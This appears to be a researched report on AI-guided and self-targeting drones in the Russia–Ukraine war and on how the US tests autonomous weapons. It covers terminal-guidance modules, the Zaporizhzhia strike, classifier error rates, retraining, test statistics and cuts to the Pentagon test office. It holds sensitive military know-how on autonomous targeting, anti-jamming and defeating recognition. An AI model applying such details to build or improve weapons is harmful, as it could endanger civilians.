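To counter jamming, a drone can use a radio that changes frequency or an optical fibre that unwinds behind it. The fibre cannot be jammed and lets the pilot steer until impact. Bondar (2026) notes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the long cable adds weight, reduces the payload and limits endurance. Onboard guidance avoids these drawbacks, but the pilot can no longer control the drone once the signal is lost.

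### Drones that follow the pilot's choice

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes TFL-1, a camera and small computer board that fits on the front of an ordinary FPV drone. In a demonstration that CSIS watched, the pilot flew the drone by hand, found a moving lorry in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the lorry and the computer took over. One algorithm tracked the lorry's movement, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the lorry's outline as the view changed.

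Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) says the computer flies the last 500 metres, while RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, gives a range of 400 to 500 metres. Pilots of a newer drone, the Kolibri, can hand over control from up to 1,000 metres away, according to DroneXL (2026), which stresses that a person still finds the target and commits the drone to the strike.

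VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, works in much the same way. If the radio link still works after the pilot locks on to a target, the pilot can adjust the drone's course slightly, for instance towards the thinnest armour on a tank. If jamming starts before the pilot finds a target, a "cruise control" mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

Russia's nearest equivalent is the Molniya, a foam and plywood aircraft that volunteers first built in garages. Its operator locks on to an object, and the software follows whatever is moving and stands out from the background. According to Bondar, the mass-produced Molniya does not classify the object. Such a tracker could not detect that it had switched from a tank to a passing bus.

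None of these is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person has designated the target. The situation can still change after the pilot chooses the target, but there is little time for this to happen. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, whereas an anti-ship Tomahawk could be in the air for half an hour. If a child steps into the road during those 18 seconds and jamming has cut the link, nobody can stop the attack.

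The ZIR module, also Ukrainian, takes over part of the pilot's search. CSIS reports that the module detects objects by itself and locks on from a kilometre away, and that its maker eventually wants it to search a set zone and attack without communications. According to CSIS, a person still decides whether to engage in Ukrainian practice.

Outside observers cannot easily tell how much of an attack the software controls. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, said in an interview that he can switch on an AI aid for the final approach. The manufacturer has credited Lancets with hits on fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such attack told CSIS that the flight path looked human-controlled.

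### Drones that choose for themselves

The V2U is a small Russian drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Its computer searches the camera's images for targets and selects one, according to Ukrainian specialists who have taken captured drones apart. Drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, so an operator may have had some contact with them, but those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Her evidence comes from open sources and interviews, including Ukrainian analysis of the wreckage, and no Russian official has supplied the software.

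The best-documented attack of this kind took place on 6 July 2026 in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Russian operators had programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian experts and officers say that once the drone was near the station, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall before reaching its target and killed a 19-year-old student and two men.

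Ukrainian investigators found no antennas on the drones, and air-defence officials detected no radio signals from the group of about six that attacked. Inside, the investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. It was not encrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the types of object to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news outlet, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article it summarises.

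The missing antennas are strong evidence that no pilot was flying the drone, but not that the drone selected a target, because its computer could have just navigated to fixed coordinates. Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing camera pictures with stored ones to navigate in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. The evidence of target selection is the list of target types, which only Ukrainian specialists have examined in the published accounts. Captured Ukrainian drones would probably reveal less, since CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it.

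Bondar told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a self-targeting Russian drone. Her report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in April, though these may have been injuries rather than deaths. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, so the deaths in Zaporizhzhia were not caused by a classification error. A pilot with working video might have steered around the building. People chose a petrol station as the target and decided, when training the software, that propane tanks should count as targets.

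This drone is close to the boundary under the test that the chair proposed in Geneva. Its operators had selected a specific site, so the software arguably only picked the aim point. But the software looked for propane tanks in general. If the drone had strayed to the wrong street and found a tank there, nothing in the description suggests that it would have aborted the attack.

Shortly after losing his post as Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov described a Ukrainian drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that he said Ukraine had tested it in strikes on occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, had already claimed that drones in an earlier test had full authority to select and kill. According to Small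 Wars Journal (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed that test and officially does not field such systems.

Official descriptions are often too vague to show whether a drone's software finds a target for itself or recognises the one its pilot has marked. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* quotes the Ukrainian defence ministry as saying that the LITAVR drone's guidance "identifies" the target and steers the drone until impact, which could mean either. In the same report, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that all systems now deployed keep a human in the loop to a considerable degree. His account is compatible with Fedorov's statement only if tests do not count as deployment.

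| Weapon or module | What the software does | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 (Ukraine) | Follows an object the pilot has marked | The maker and soldiers who have used it |
| VGI-9 (Ukraine) | Follows an object the pilot has marked | Manufacturers, to CSIS |
| ZIR (Ukraine) | Detects objects and locks on; a person decides to engage | The maker, to CSIS |
| Lancet (Russia) | Refines the final approach to a target people have chosen | A Russian operator; Ukrainian specialists doubt it in one attack |
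| Molniya, mass-produced (Russia) | Follows a moving object the operator has marked | Bondar, largely from Russian sources |
| Molniya, tested since May 2026 (Russia) | Selects a type of object near a programmed destination | Ukrainian officials and investigators, to Kramer |
| V2U, late 2025 (Russia) | Searches for targets and selects one | Ukrainian analysts of wreckage; Bondar thinks it likely |
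| Unnamed drone tested in Crimea (Ukraine) | Selects targets without a radio link | Fedorov, to Kramer |

Investigators have also found the Jetson Orin in an upgraded Shahed attack drone and in the S-71M cruise missile. This is weaker evidence that these weapons choose their own targets, because the same computer can also be used to navigate or to follow a marked object.

### Camera, computer and training data

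A drone's camera limits how far away its software can recognise a target. Suppose a cheap camera takes pictures 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees. At 1,000 metres the picture spans about 1,155 metres of ground, so each pixel covers about 1.8 metres and a seven-metre lorry is about four pixels long. At 500 metres the lorry is about eight pixels long, and at 100 metres about 39. Software can follow a four-pixel blob along a road, but neither software nor a person could tell from it whether the lorry was military or civilian. A narrower lens would make the lorry larger in the picture but show less of the surroundings, which makes flying and searching harder.

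Many FPV drones still carry low-resolution analogue cameras because they are cheap and reliable. These are good enough when a pilot has already identified the target. A drone that searches by itself needs a better picture and a faster computer, since it must repeatedly scan the whole scene for every type of target. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that draws a box around each object it detects and labels it with a category and a confidence score.

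Price probably explains why most drones only follow targets and don't recognise them. A TFL-1 module, which follows targets, costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS. The Jetson Orin, which can run recognition software, starts at $249, according to Tom's Hardware. That would have added more than 80 per cent to the price of a basic Molniya drone, which originally cost about $300. Price may not remain a barrier, because The Fourth Law told CSIS that it had made object recognition run on very cheap hardware.

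Developers must also decide which categories the software will recognise. ZIR's categories include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery, air-defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. Software that recognises civilian cars can avoid them or attack soldiers who are driving them, so someone has to choose which categories count as targets. A category such as "tank" may also not distinguish Russian vehicles from Ukrainian ones, because both armies use tanks of the same Soviet designs.

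CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train their software on footage from their own operations, pictures from social media and selections from the defence ministry's collection. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, told Kramer that developers had trained the Zaporizhzhia drone in virtual reality. Simulated pictures are cheap and can show a propane tank from every angle, but they may leave out the dirt, smoke and shadows that a real camera records. Social media footage has a different bias, because soldiers are more likely to post a burning tank than an uneventful flight over a village. A developer who relies on it may collect thousands of images of tanks but very few of tractors.

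Designers must also decide what a drone does when its target disappears behind trees or smoke. It can continue to the last known position, look for the target again, or abandon the attack. Looking again, which engineers call reacquisition, recovers many targets but may pick up a similar object nearby. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian specialist describes a drone that an operator guides to the right area and that begins its own search after losing contact. He warns that if the drone instead flew 200 kilometres to the area by itself, an error on the way could lead it to endanger friendly troops or civilians.

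### Ten military vehicles among 200 civilian ones

An invented example shows how much depends on the threshold and the surroundings. A drone searches an area with 10 military and 200 civilian vehicles. At its normal threshold, the classifier flags 90 per cent of military vehicles as targets and, by mistake, 2 per cent of civilian ones:

correct targets = 10 × 0.90 = 9

wrong targets = 200 × 0.02 = 4

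The developers could raise the threshold, or the army could send the same drone somewhere with different buildings, vegetation and light.

| | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Correct targets | Wrong targets | Share of flagged vehicles that are military |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal threshold, familiar terrain | 90% | 2% | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Stricter threshold, familiar terrain | 70% | 0.5% | 7 | 1 | 88% |
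| Normal threshold, unfamiliar terrain | 60% | 5% | 6 | 10 | 38% |

With the stricter threshold, the classifier misses two more military vehicles but flags three fewer civilian ones. An army might accept that trade in a town but not in a trench line under attack. In unfamiliar terrain the classifier does worse on both counts, missing more military vehicles and flagging more civilian ones. For example, its training pictures may have shown tanks mostly against snow, so that it learned to associate dark shapes on white ground with tanks. Raising the threshold would remove some of the wrong targets, but the classifier would then miss even more military vehicles, when it already misses too many.

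A test can easily hide all this if it uses equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. Suppose it uses 100 pictures of each. At the normal threshold the classifier flags 90 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones, so 98 per cent of what it flags is military. In the field the figure is 69 per cent, even though the classifier is no worse, because there are 20 civilian vehicles for every military one. For every 100 military vehicles there are 2,000 civilian ones, and the classifier flags 90 of the former and 40 of the latter. Even in unfamiliar terrain, the balanced test would show it flagging 60 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, or 92 per cent military.

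Overall accuracy is even more misleading. In the unfamiliar terrain, the classifier correctly classifies 6 military and 190 civilian vehicles, or 196 out of 210 (93 per cent). Software that labelled every vehicle civilian would score higher, at 95 per cent.

The number of civilian vehicles in an area matters as much as the drone's error rate. A drone that mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets would produce 40 wrong targets among 2,000 vehicles, but none on a stretch of front that civilians have left. The same drone could therefore be acceptable in one place and reckless ten kilometres away. To judge this, a commander needs an estimate of local traffic and an error rate measured in similar conditions.

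The error rate must also be measured per vehicle, not per picture, because a camera takes many pictures a second. If each picture of a civilian vehicle carried an independent 2 per cent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match in ten pictures would be 18 per cent, or about 37 of the 200 vehicles. Successive pictures resemble one another, so the real increase would be smaller. Designers can require a match in several pictures in a row before the drone attacks, but this takes a little longer and may lose a target that is visible only briefly.

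A pilot who chooses the target can discard the four wrong boxes before the drone strikes, though the experiments on over-reliance suggest that pilots would miss some. Kramer also reports the opposite argument, that recognition software should be compulsory because it lets a drone check what it is about to hit, which an ordinary shell cannot do. This is persuasive if the drone replaces unguided artillery and aborts when it finds no match. It is not very persuasive if the drone replaces a piloted one or has propane tanks on its target list.

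### Hit rates with and without automatic guidance

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. Elsewhere, CSIS reports that automatic guidance raises the success rate from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges imply an increase of 3.5 to 8 times. Compared with a very skilled pilot, the gain would be closer to twofold. The success rates are estimates from interviews, some with companies that sell the guidance, and CSIS did not run trials.

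The claims for TFL-1 are more specific. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, said in a statement reported by Litnarovych that TFL-1 had made strikes two to four times as effective. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, all of the first 10 trial launches hit, but the Nemesis brigade reported success in about half of its first 20 combat uses. Defence Matters says that no third party has verified the headline figures and that the companies have published nothing on recognition ranges or false locks, in which the software locks on to the wrong object.

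The samples are also small. A module that hit 75 per cent of the time would still hit ten out of ten in about one in 18 sets of trials. Ten hits in 20 combat uses are compatible with a true rate between about 27 and 73 per cent. But the drop from trials to combat is to be expected when the enemy hides, moves and jams. The brigade's figure is more useful than the company's because the brigade had less reason to overstate the product's performance.

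The sources also do not specify which launches they count. A pilot can switch on TFL-1 only after reaching the area and finding a target. If the figure for TFL-1 covers only drones that got that far, it leaves out those that crashed or lost their signal on the way, which may account for many of the failures in the 10 to 15 per cent figure.

Automatic guidance can be worth buying even if it performs worse than its makers claim. If 15 per cent of ordinary drones hit their targets, an army uses an average of 6.7 drones per hit. A module that adds 20 per cent to the price of a drone and raises the hit rate to 50 per cent reduces this to two drones, which together cost as much as 2.4 ordinary ones. This saving helps explain why both armies adopted automatic guidance without waiting for independent trials.

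These figures all measure whether a drone reached the target its pilot had marked. By the same measure, a drone that selects its own targets would succeed even if it chose and hit a school bus. There are no comparable public figures on how often the V2U or the self-targeting Molniya selects the wrong target.

### Updates from combat data

Camouflage, decoys and new vehicles soon make a classifier out of date. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Ukrainian engineers respond to Russian tricks by frequently retraining their software on recent footage. CSIS says they prefer small models trained on small image sets, because these are quick to retrain and run on cheap chips.

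Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by sound, gives an idea of how quickly a recognition system can be updated. Its team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, and then updates every sensor remotely. In 1991, the corrected Patriot software took ten days just to reach Dhahran. In the invented example, new pictures from the unfamiliar terrain might restore the classifier's original performance, so that the next drone would flag nine military vehicles instead of six, and four civilian ones instead of ten.

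The pictures that developers get back, however, over-represent drones with a video link, which show the pilot what they are about to hit and provide a recording that developers can use. A V2U without a modem sends nothing, so its developers cannot learn from its mistakes unless somebody recovers the drone or films the attack. Developers are therefore least likely to get records of wrong target selections from the weapons for which they most need them.

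Retraining can also make a classifier worse at something it used to do well. Suppose an update teaches it to recognise tanks under camouflage nets, and it now flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and 4 per cent of civilian ones. A balanced test of 200 pictures would show five more correct flags and only two more wrong ones, but among the 10 military and 200 civilian vehicles, the number of wrong targets would double from four to eight. Operators would notice that the drone was finding more tanks, but they might have no way to notice the extra wrong targets unless someone had retested the update in a realistic mixture of traffic.

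Even the basic division of work between operator and machine can change while a drone keeps the same name. The Molniya that soldiers learned to use in 2025 attacked targets its operator had marked. Since May 2026 Russia has tested a version that selects its own target, a change large enough to raise the question of a new legal review. The V2U lost its modem between one summer and the following autumn, so operators could no longer contact it after launch.

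Short training makes such changes easier to miss. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, and UAS Vision says new operators can reportedly learn TFL-1 in about ten seconds. This is a great advantage for an army that is short of pilots. But ten seconds is only long enough to learn which switch to flip, so such brief training can't teach operators that the software confuses tractors with artillery after the harvest.

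Units may also begin to retrain their drones' software themselves instead of relying on the factory. Kronshtadt, a Russian manufacturer, offers a system called Mushtra-E that collects pictures from a user's own drones, retrains their recognition software and loads it back on to them. One version is for units in the field. Bondar does not report that any unit has used it in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. If such systems spread, two neighbouring units could fly the same model of drone with software that treats different things as targets, and an operator who moved between them would have to find out what the new unit's software had been trained to recognise.

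## What testing can and cannot show: the United States test programme

A soldier who receives a drone with retrained software has to rely on whoever tested it. The Pentagon has published detailed rules for testing autonomous weapons and other military AI, but in 2025 it cut about two-thirds of the civilian posts in the office that oversees the final tests.

### One aircraft and the stages of testing

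The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet fighter that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force. The Air Force wants it to fly alongside a crewed fighter and take directions from that fighter's pilot, so it calls the aircraft semi-autonomous. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) describes the aircraft's two layers of software. One handles the basics of flying. The other, which Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing, turns a person's broad directions into specific manoeuvres.

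To verify such an aircraft, testers might check that the autopilot still has the correct weight after the aircraft has burned half its fuel, if the specification requires this. To validate it, they find out whether it helps a fighter pilot. An aircraft could meet every line of its specification and still fail validation because directing it takes more attention than a pilot in combat can spare.

Both kinds of checking begin in developmental testing, where engineers and test pilots look for faults while the design can still change. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. On 6 April 2026 one crashed shortly after takeoff and was a total loss, though nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed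 the change after a joint review with the Air Force. Flights had resumed by 21 May. The statement does not explain why seven months of flights had not exposed the error.

Operational testing, with typical users in combat-like conditions, comes later, and the YFQ-42A had not reached it when it crashed. Its rival, Anduril's YFQ-44A, had come a little closer. That April, airmen from an experimental unit flew it in place of engineers and test pilots. Their exercise focused on deploying and maintaining the aircraft, so it was not a full operational test. But ordinary users operate equipment in ways that engineers would not, and a programme benefits from discovering this early.

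### What the Pentagon asks of developers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It comes from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the independent office that judges whether weapons work before troops receive them. The programme manager is formally responsible for many requirements that only the developer can meet.

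The manual requires developers to give testers access to the training data, the technical specifications of the AI models and records of where the data came from. Testers should also help shape contracts so that the government can obtain the trained models and the methods used to train them. Without these materials, a tester can observe that a classifier confuses tractors with tanks but may not discover that its training data contained no tractors.

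The testers, however, withhold one set of data from the developers. Developers train a model on one set of examples, adjust it with a second and share a third with the testers. The fourth, the independent test set, must contain no examples from the other three and must include unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs. If developers could see it, they might tune the software to those pictures, and a good score would no longer predict how the software handles new ones.

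Testers must also examine the people using the system. The manual covers how well users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The crew of the *Gettysburg* failed to recognise such behaviour when their own equipment was faulty, and took a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

For the earlier stage, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends methods but does not require them. It warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. For example, "avoid civilian vehicles" is untestable until it is restated as a measurable limit, such as "flag no more than 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, in daylight, at 500 metres", and someone has to decide that 2 per cent is acceptable.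 The guidebook also notes that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from its user to its designers, developers and testers. This is close to Trabucco's view of control, and it makes an untestable requirement a safety concern as well as a paperwork fault.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Both are to be added when test procedures mature. Until then, a programme that uses either has less guidance on the software whose behaviour is hardest to foresee.

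### Thirty faultless trials

Suppose a weapon fails in a fixed fraction *p* of its uses, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers who have seen no failures can set an upper limit on *p* by asking how high it could be before such a run of luck became implausible. With the usual standard of 95 per cent confidence, "implausible" means a chance of less than one in 20:

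(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 30 trials: p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A munition that has attacked the right target in all 30 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 9.5 per cent. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 faultless trials, which would take more than eight years at one a day. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 in total. When the number of faultless trials is large, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by that number.

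| Number of trials | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 10% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

The 9.5 per cent figure is a limit, not an estimate, so the munition may be much better than that. Engineers usually have other reasons to think it is, such as tests of its parts, but the 30 trials alone cannot show it.

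Rare failures matter because armed forces use some weapons very often. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, or one in 20,500. To show beforehand that the rate would be lower, testers would have needed about 61,000 flights without a shootdown. Many of the 41,000 flights probably never came near a battery, so the rate per encounter was higher and somewhat easier to test for. Even so, no air force could have flown enough test sorties past a Patriot battery to rule out such a failure rate.

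These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty flights over the same desert in the same week share the same light and terrain, and if the classifier fails only in snow, none of them will reveal the failure. Similarly, a thousand short trials of Patriot, each with a freshly started computer, would not have revealed the clock error at Dhahran.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

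An enemy breaks both assumptions on purpose. Paul Scharre describes a small example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were training a robot to detect people. For six days they improved its software while a squad of Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day the engineers parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from far away and touch it without being detected.

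In one test, eight Marines reached a robot without its software detecting any of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind branches stripped from a fir tree.

The engineers had trained the software on people walking, so it had learned to find walking people. A human guard would have noticed giggling coming from a box. More days of the same training, or an independent test set of new pictures of walking Marines, would have raised the software's score without helping it on the seventh day.

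Eight attempts were nevertheless enough to expose the weakness. If the software detected such tricks more than about 31 per cent of the time, all eight attempts would have succeeded less than one time in 20. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, which the two under the box hardly were, so the true limit is higher. A few trials by people trying to defeat a system can thus be more informative than thousands by people trying to operate it, which is why the guidebook recommends adversarial testing.

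Even adversarial testing cannot produce a failure rate for the next war, because that rate depends partly on what the enemy does. Imagine a detector that misses 1 per cent of walking soldiers and every soldier under a box. If half of the enemy's soldiers start using boxes, its overall miss rate rises from 1 per cent to 50.5 per cent, even though the detector has not changed. Hall (2017), then an analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, acknowledged in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that operators were finding it harder to predict how a system would perform against an adaptive adversary. He wanted more modelling, simulation and experiments.

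### What simulation adds

In simulation, testers can run 3,000 engagements overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as an airliner crossing the path of an interceptor. They can also repeat an engagement while changing only one thing. The Pentagon's manual calls for testers to combine live equipment with simulators that people operate and with forces that exist only in software, partly so that they can explore failures safely.

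The 3,000 simulated engagements measure how often the weapon fails in the simulator. If the simulator's programmers assumed that every friendly aircraft answers an electronic challenge, the simulation will never show a Patriot shooting down a Tornado whose transmitter has lost power, however many times they run it. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty without correcting that mistake, so the result looks more certain but is no more accurate.

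For this reason the manual requires a simulation to undergo its own verification and validation, then accreditation, an official decision that it is good enough for a stated purpose. DOT&E likewise insists on live data to validate digital models and keep them up to date. A simulator validated for summer fields in one country may be useless for winter streets in another.

Live trials are too few to check a simulator's failure rate directly. If a weapon fails 1 per cent of the time, as its simulator predicts, thirty live trials have a 74 per cent chance of producing no failures. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the chance is still 21 per cent, so a clean record is weak evidence that the simulator is right. Testers learn more by comparing simulated and real flights on quantities they can measure every time, such as the distance at which the camera first detects a vehicle. If the real camera detects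 lorries at 400 metres and the simulated one at 700, the simulator needs correcting before testers can trust its failure rate.

### A drone boat on a tow line

On 23 June 2025 the US Navy was preparing to test software for self-driving boats off California. The boats' engines were in neutral and their autonomy was switched off as support vessels towed them out of harbour, but one boat suddenly accelerated. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, gives the fullest account.

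The boat's autonomy mode had come on, which required it to stay 80 metres from every other object. It was still tied to the towboat, presumably by a shorter line. It sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. It then headed towards him. Another captain steered his vessel between them, and a third boat rescued the man, who was not seriously injured. The episode took about three minutes.

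A safety investigation traced the accident to an operator on the dock, who had accidentally sent a message that released the lock on autonomy mode. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who also blamed an "inadvertent command" but would not say whether a person or a technical fault had produced it. In August an unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that human error and software failures had caused both this accident and a collision between two drone boats that July. The person said the software failures included poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. L3Harris, which supplied the software on the towed boat, said the operator was not its employee.

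Most of the cause lay in the boat's design rather than in the slip of the finger. Developers had built in the 80-metre rule, which is sensible in open water but impossible to obey on a tow line, and had let one remote message remove the lock. The crews set the boat up correctly before the tow, but once it moved, the captain had no way to take control of it. Engineers later added a physical button that blocks such commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently. Either design change could have been in the original requirement if somebody had considered that the boat might be towed.

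The consequences of this trial failure were fairly limited. The programme's leaders had not yet been willing to put live ammunition on such boats. Witnesses saw the failure, an investigation and a fix followed, and rival companies began to share safety lessons.

### Retesting after an update

A run of 3,000 faultless trials is direct evidence only about the software version tested. After an update, testers can rely on the old results only for whatever the change could not have affected. That is very hard to establish with a retrained neural network, because retraining can alter its response to any picture.

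The usual safeguard is regression testing, in which testers repeat old tests on the new version to find anything that has stopped working. Repeating live trials after every update would be impractical for software that changes monthly, but testers can reuse stored pictures at almost no cost. In the invented Ukrainian example, the retrained classifier flagged 4 per cent of civilian vehicles, up from 2 per cent for the old one. With 100 civilian pictures, testers would expect only two extra false matches, which chance alone could easily produce. With 2,000, they would expect 80 false matches instead of 40 and would be very unlikely to miss the change.

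A stored test set becomes less useful if developers learn its results after every update, because they gradually fit the software to it, even if they never see the pictures. The manual therefore says the independent set should grow over time. It also requires each programme to decide in advance what will trigger new operational tests after a weapon reaches the troops, and to watch for changes in the design or surroundings that might call for them. A weapon can need retesting even if its software hasn't changed, for instance when enemy soldiers start hiding under cardboard boxes.

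Testers must also support ways to monitor fielded systems, including automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. This could be the manual's most useful provision for commanders, since it would let them undo a bad update without waiting for a corrected one. Returning to an earlier version works only if the developers have kept it and the weapon can still load it.

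### The cuts at the test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shed every function that the law did not require. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* reports that his order capped the office at 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to four, then up to five. The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons besides the cuts. There were about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January. The January figure would have been almost six if the list had stayed the same length.

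The disruption went beyond the loss of posts. According to Legis1, a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the remaining staff took on extra programmes, some outside their main expertise. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the GAO's conclusion that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". The office had been expanding its oversight of programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, an area that matters for new technology. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. The GAO now suggests that Congress consider whether to require such oversight explicitly.

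The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request would make further cuts, reducing the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the same year, a Senate bill would give the office new duties for autonomous weapons.

### Whether combat is the better test

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes Hegseth's order as saying that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected the cut to save $300 million a year. His concern about delay is serious, because people also die when a useful weapon arrives two years late, and test reports do not include those deaths. In Ukraine, jamming and camouflage change so quickly that a drone could be obsolete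 by the time a long test programme approved it.

A year of use in war evidently did not remove every fault from Anduril's Ghost X drone. Anduril told Reuters that the drone, which reached the Ukrainian front in December 2023, showed the company had acted on the lessons of earlier that year. But in a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers. The company blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed.

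A separate GAO report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), found that the Pentagon's test policies needed updating to support faster delivery. According to ExecutiveGov, the policies lacked elements such as early involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing and continuous feedback from users. CNAS (2025) adds that safety rules for tests should take account of the lower risk to human life when a system has nobody on board. These are good reasons to involve testers earlier and let them work faster, but both are difficult with half as many testers.

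Defenders of independent testing reply that combat reveals faults after they have killed someone, and often leaves no usable record, as happened with American Patriot batteries in 1991 and with V2U drones that carried no modem. Even when a drone films its attack, its developers may never learn what it failed to detect or how many civilian vehicles it correctly left alone. Without those numbers, they cannot calculate an error rate. Former officials also told the magazine that the Pentagon might lose an "honest broker".

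A Navy exercise in May 2025 illustrates why that role matters, because sailors documented problems that the software's maker had little incentive to record. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that drone boats running Anduril's software rejected their inputs and stopped, and that personnel had to tow them in until nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But four sailors wrote in the follow-up report that the company had given the military misleading guidance, and warned of possible deaths if nobody corrected the software.

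Each side is right about a different kind of fault. Combat quickly exposes a drone that loses its signal in half of its flights, because the failure is common and the pilot sees it happen. But combat is a dangerous way to discover that an air-defence system will mistake one friendly aircraft in several thousand for a missile. Independent testers cannot measure a rate that low either, as the arithmetic shows. But they can search for circumstances that would cause such a mistake, such as a broken transmitter or a boat on a tow line, before live ammunition is issued.

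## United States Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 Senate bill

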